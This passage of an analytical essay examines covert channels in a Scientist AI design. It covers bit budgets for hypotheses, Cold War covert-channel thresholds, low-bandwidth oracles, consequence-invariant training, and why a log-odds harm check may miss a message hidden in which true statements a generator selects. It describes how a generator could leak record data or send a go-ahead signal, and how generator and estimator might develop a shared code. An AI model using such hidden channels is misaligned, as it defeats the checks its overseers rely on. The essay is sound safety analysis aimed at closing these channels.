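Because the bits add up, a limit that looks strict for one hypothesis can be loose for a long series. Suppose a reviewer wants 1,000 hypotheses to carry at most 16 bits in total, the length of the patient's record number in the earlier example. If each hypothesis has two unsettled assumptions, the reviewer would have to flip each assumption about 45% of the time. Since that is nearly random, the reviewer might as well set each assumption by coin toss, which would close the channel completely.

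Capping the number of hypotheses also limits accumulation. If a generator may write only ten hypotheses after reading a given record, they can carry at most 310 bits about it, at 31.0 bits each. The cap has to cover all copies of the generator together, because 100 copies with a cap of ten each can still write 1,000 hypotheses. The total also can't exceed the size of the secret.

A receiver without memory can't collect a message piece by piece. Scientist AI's estimator keeps no memory between questions, but the context supplied with a question can serve as one. If somebody pastes ten earlier hypotheses into that context, the estimator receives all 310 bits at once. A person can also collect the message over time by saving published hypotheses.

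### Limits set for other systems

The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computer systems included numerical limits for covert channels. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the criteria, treats more than 100 bits per second as a high rate. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a terminal normally displayed it. The guideline considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, because they were deeply embedded in the design of shared computers and reducing them could be very costly. It recommends that systems be able to record the use of channels that might exceed one bit every ten seconds, wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and respond.

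These thresholds reflect the technology of the time and the cost of closing channels, not the value of the information. At 1 bit per second, a channel can leak 10.8 kilobytes a day. A generator that writes one lake hypothesis an hour, at 31.0 bits each, leaks less than 0.01 bits per second. That is below even the threshold for recording, but a single hypothesis could identify one record among two billion.

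*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information leaks from systems that fail only if information leaks continuously at a high enough rate. A limit in bits per second suits the second kind. A hypothesis generator that has read a patient's record is the first kind, so it needs a limit on the total amount of information it can leak.

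In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) showed that even a channel with zero capacity can be dangerous. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. The average rate falls towards zero as the message grows, so the capacity is zero. But a four-bit message takes only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units and arrives without error. To supplement capacity, they proposed a "small message criterion", which specifies how long a message the designers will tolerate, how quickly it may arrive and how accurately. For hypotheses, the number of texts could replace time. A reviewer might tolerate a channel that needs 1,000 hypotheses to reveal a record number, but not one that needs ten.

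Current US guidance gives no figure for how much covert-channel bandwidth is acceptable. *SC-31*, a security control from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only calls for organisations to look for possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. It is not part of NIST's standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems.

In the AI safety paper *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose each answer from a short fixed list. They were concerned that an oracle might manipulate the people who read its answers, and choosing from a list leaves it little room to do so. A list of 16 options, for example, limits each answer to at most four bits.

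The same approach could work for some scientific questions. Researchers could write 16 explanations of the green lakes and ask the system to choose one. But the system could then never propose an explanation that the researchers had missed, which is much of the reason for having a hypothesis generator. If the system wrote the list itself, it could again hide information in the wording and content of the items. Each choice from a list of 16 can carry four bits, so 250 answers could carry 1,000. Four bits are also more than enough for a go-ahead signal, so the people who write the list still have to consider what each item could trigger.

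### Does a channel matter if nothing wants to use it?

A channel's capacity is how much a generator could send through it, even if the generator has no tendency to do so. LawZero aims to remove that tendency, and its case starts with separating the generator from the estimator. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the generator to an untrusted prover and the estimator to a less powerful but trustworthy verifier. In proof systems, a verifier can benefit from an untrusted prover's advice because it checks the argument itself. On this view, the generator can sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments without making the system unsafe, as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them and the generator can act only with the estimator's approval.

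The estimator's neutrality is supposed to come from consequence-invariant training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the need for this with the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict Brazil's results. The player can guarantee an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then deliberately losing the match. An AI system could learn to do the same if its training rewarded it for how its released predictions turned out. Scientist AI's estimator therefore learns only from a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues rule out any training signal that favours an estimator because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers, and they also bar developers from choosing between saved versions of the estimator on that basis.

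The estimator can still learn to predict the effects of its answers. In one possible design, it learns explanations from past data and uses them to predict the future, but training doesn't let errors in those predictions change the explanations. The estimator then has no incentive to choose beliefs about the past for their effects.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement. Let σ be a relabelling that swaps possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. If Q is an estimator and σQ is the same estimator with the futures swapped, a training objective J is consequence-invariant when

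J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ

The training updates must also treat the two estimators alike. An objective that rewarded Q for bringing about one of two equally likely futures instead of the other would break this rule, because swapping the futures would change the reward.

In one example, a number starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time, and the estimator's released predictions influence the direction. Swapping left and right gives a mirror image of every future. An estimator that is invariant under this swap can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it must match any push at one position with an equal and opposite push at the mirrored position. It could still steer the number to zero, which the swap leaves in place. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist. The training requirement also guarantees less than the example assumes, because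 an imperfect estimator may not be invariant even if its training is.

The estimator's lack of memory is a further safeguard because it makes it harder for the estimator to pursue a plan across many questions.

This is a serious reply to the worry that an estimator might learn to influence the world, and it removes one known cause of hidden codes. In the loan experiment described earlier, a model developed a code because training gave its summaries credit for later decisions. But the ban concerns effects after release. If developers reward the generator during training for statements that help the estimator make better predictions, they again give its text credit for a later step. The two parts could then develop a shared code because it improves accuracy, even if neither has a goal in the outside world. Bengio and colleagues expect training to penalise explanations that don't support their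 conclusions, but a code carried by the choice between good explanations might avoid the penalty.

The case also doesn't cover a generator that somebody has deliberately tampered with. That generator would have a motive from outside the training process.

### The estimator checks truth, not selection

The main objection is that the estimator checks whether each statement is true, but not why the generator chose it. Suppose all 20 lakes in the region illustrate the phosphorus hypothesis equally well. The estimator would give the same high probability to any three of them, so the generator could still choose any of the 1,140 possible sets of three. The comparison with proof systems has the same problem. A verifier can check that a proof is valid, but if a theorem has many valid proofs, the prover can still send a message by choosing one of them.

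The Monty Hall problem shows that the reason for a statement can carry information that its truth alone does not. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door that hides a goat, and chooses at random if two doors qualify. This time he opens door 3. If the contestant considered only the fact that door 3 hides a goat, the chance that the car is behind door 2 would be 1/2. Taking into account how the host chose the door raises that chance to 2/3.

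Bengio and colleagues' model of the world has variables that represent which statements were selected for the training data, but none that represent which statements the generator selected.

One reply is that the estimator could give a probability to a direct claim about the selection, such as "The generator would have named other lakes if it had read a different record", because the claim is either true or false. That probability would be useful if the training data included many of the generator's outputs together with the records it had read. With only one hypothesis, however, it may be impossible to distinguish a message from an innocent choice. The estimator should also work without the generator's help, because otherwise the generator would be proposing the explanations of its own behaviour.

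### Can a harm check catch a hidden message?

A second reply relies on the scaffold's harm check, which compares the probability of a specified harm, H, with and without the release on a log-odds scale:

Δ = logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld), where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If Δ reaches a threshold, the scaffold returns "no prediction". LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The estimator gives a 55% chance of success and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7.

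In principle, this check also covers hidden messages, because it applies to any harm a release would cause, by whatever route. If naming three particular lakes would trigger an attack, an estimator with that information would predict the harm even if the hypothesis was true. But the scaffold would have to check the text of the hypothesis as well as the number. In Bengio and colleagues' formal definitions, a released answer is either a number or "no prediction", so the check doesn't evaluate statements that accompany the number.

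The estimator may have no evidence about the code. Suppose it assigns a one in 10,000 chance that somebody is waiting for a signal, and treats each of the 1,140 sets of lakes as equally likely to be that signal. Naming a given set then adds only about one in 11 million to the probability of harm. If the initial probability was one in 1,000, Δ is about 0.0001, far too small for any practical threshold. Δ is also the same for every set, so any threshold that blocked the real signal would block all the other sets too. The check becomes useful once developers have discovered the code and added it to the data. Until then, the scaffold could choose the lakes itself, using explicit, audited criteria.

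### What the 2026 safety theorem covers

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous estimator. They call an estimator dangerous if its answers, after passing the harm check, would together raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. They sort all possible estimators into bands with similar training loss. The bound is

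P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any band before training, and training can multiply that share by at most *C*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous estimator would be at most one in a million. Nobody can compute *R* or *C* directly, so the bound is useful only if there are good reasons to believe both are small.

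The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine an estimator that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies per user, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of estimators made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The argument for a small *C* is that consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal favouring the dangerous estimators.

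The argument for a small *R* concerns harms that take many errors or very large ones, so it doesn't fit a meaning-level channel well. The generator could send a message through its choice of lakes even if the estimator gave every statement the correct probability. A go-ahead signal might also need only one release.

Accumulation is also a problem for the harm check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the total increase would be 10, enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 2%. They therefore have to assume separately that the whole series of answers would stay within the limit even with an ideal estimator. They suggest a risk budget shared among all releases as one possible remedy. A reviewer could set a similar budget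 for hidden information. With a budget of 100 bits per secret, a generator could release three lake hypotheses at 31.0 bits each, or 94 at 1.06 bits each.

The theorem concerns a single estimator. It doesn't cover people who misuse honest predictions, or the safety of agents built around the estimator. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work whether the guarantees still hold when several estimators interact. This gap is important for covert channels because one system's hypotheses can become the input of another, which could then be the receiver.
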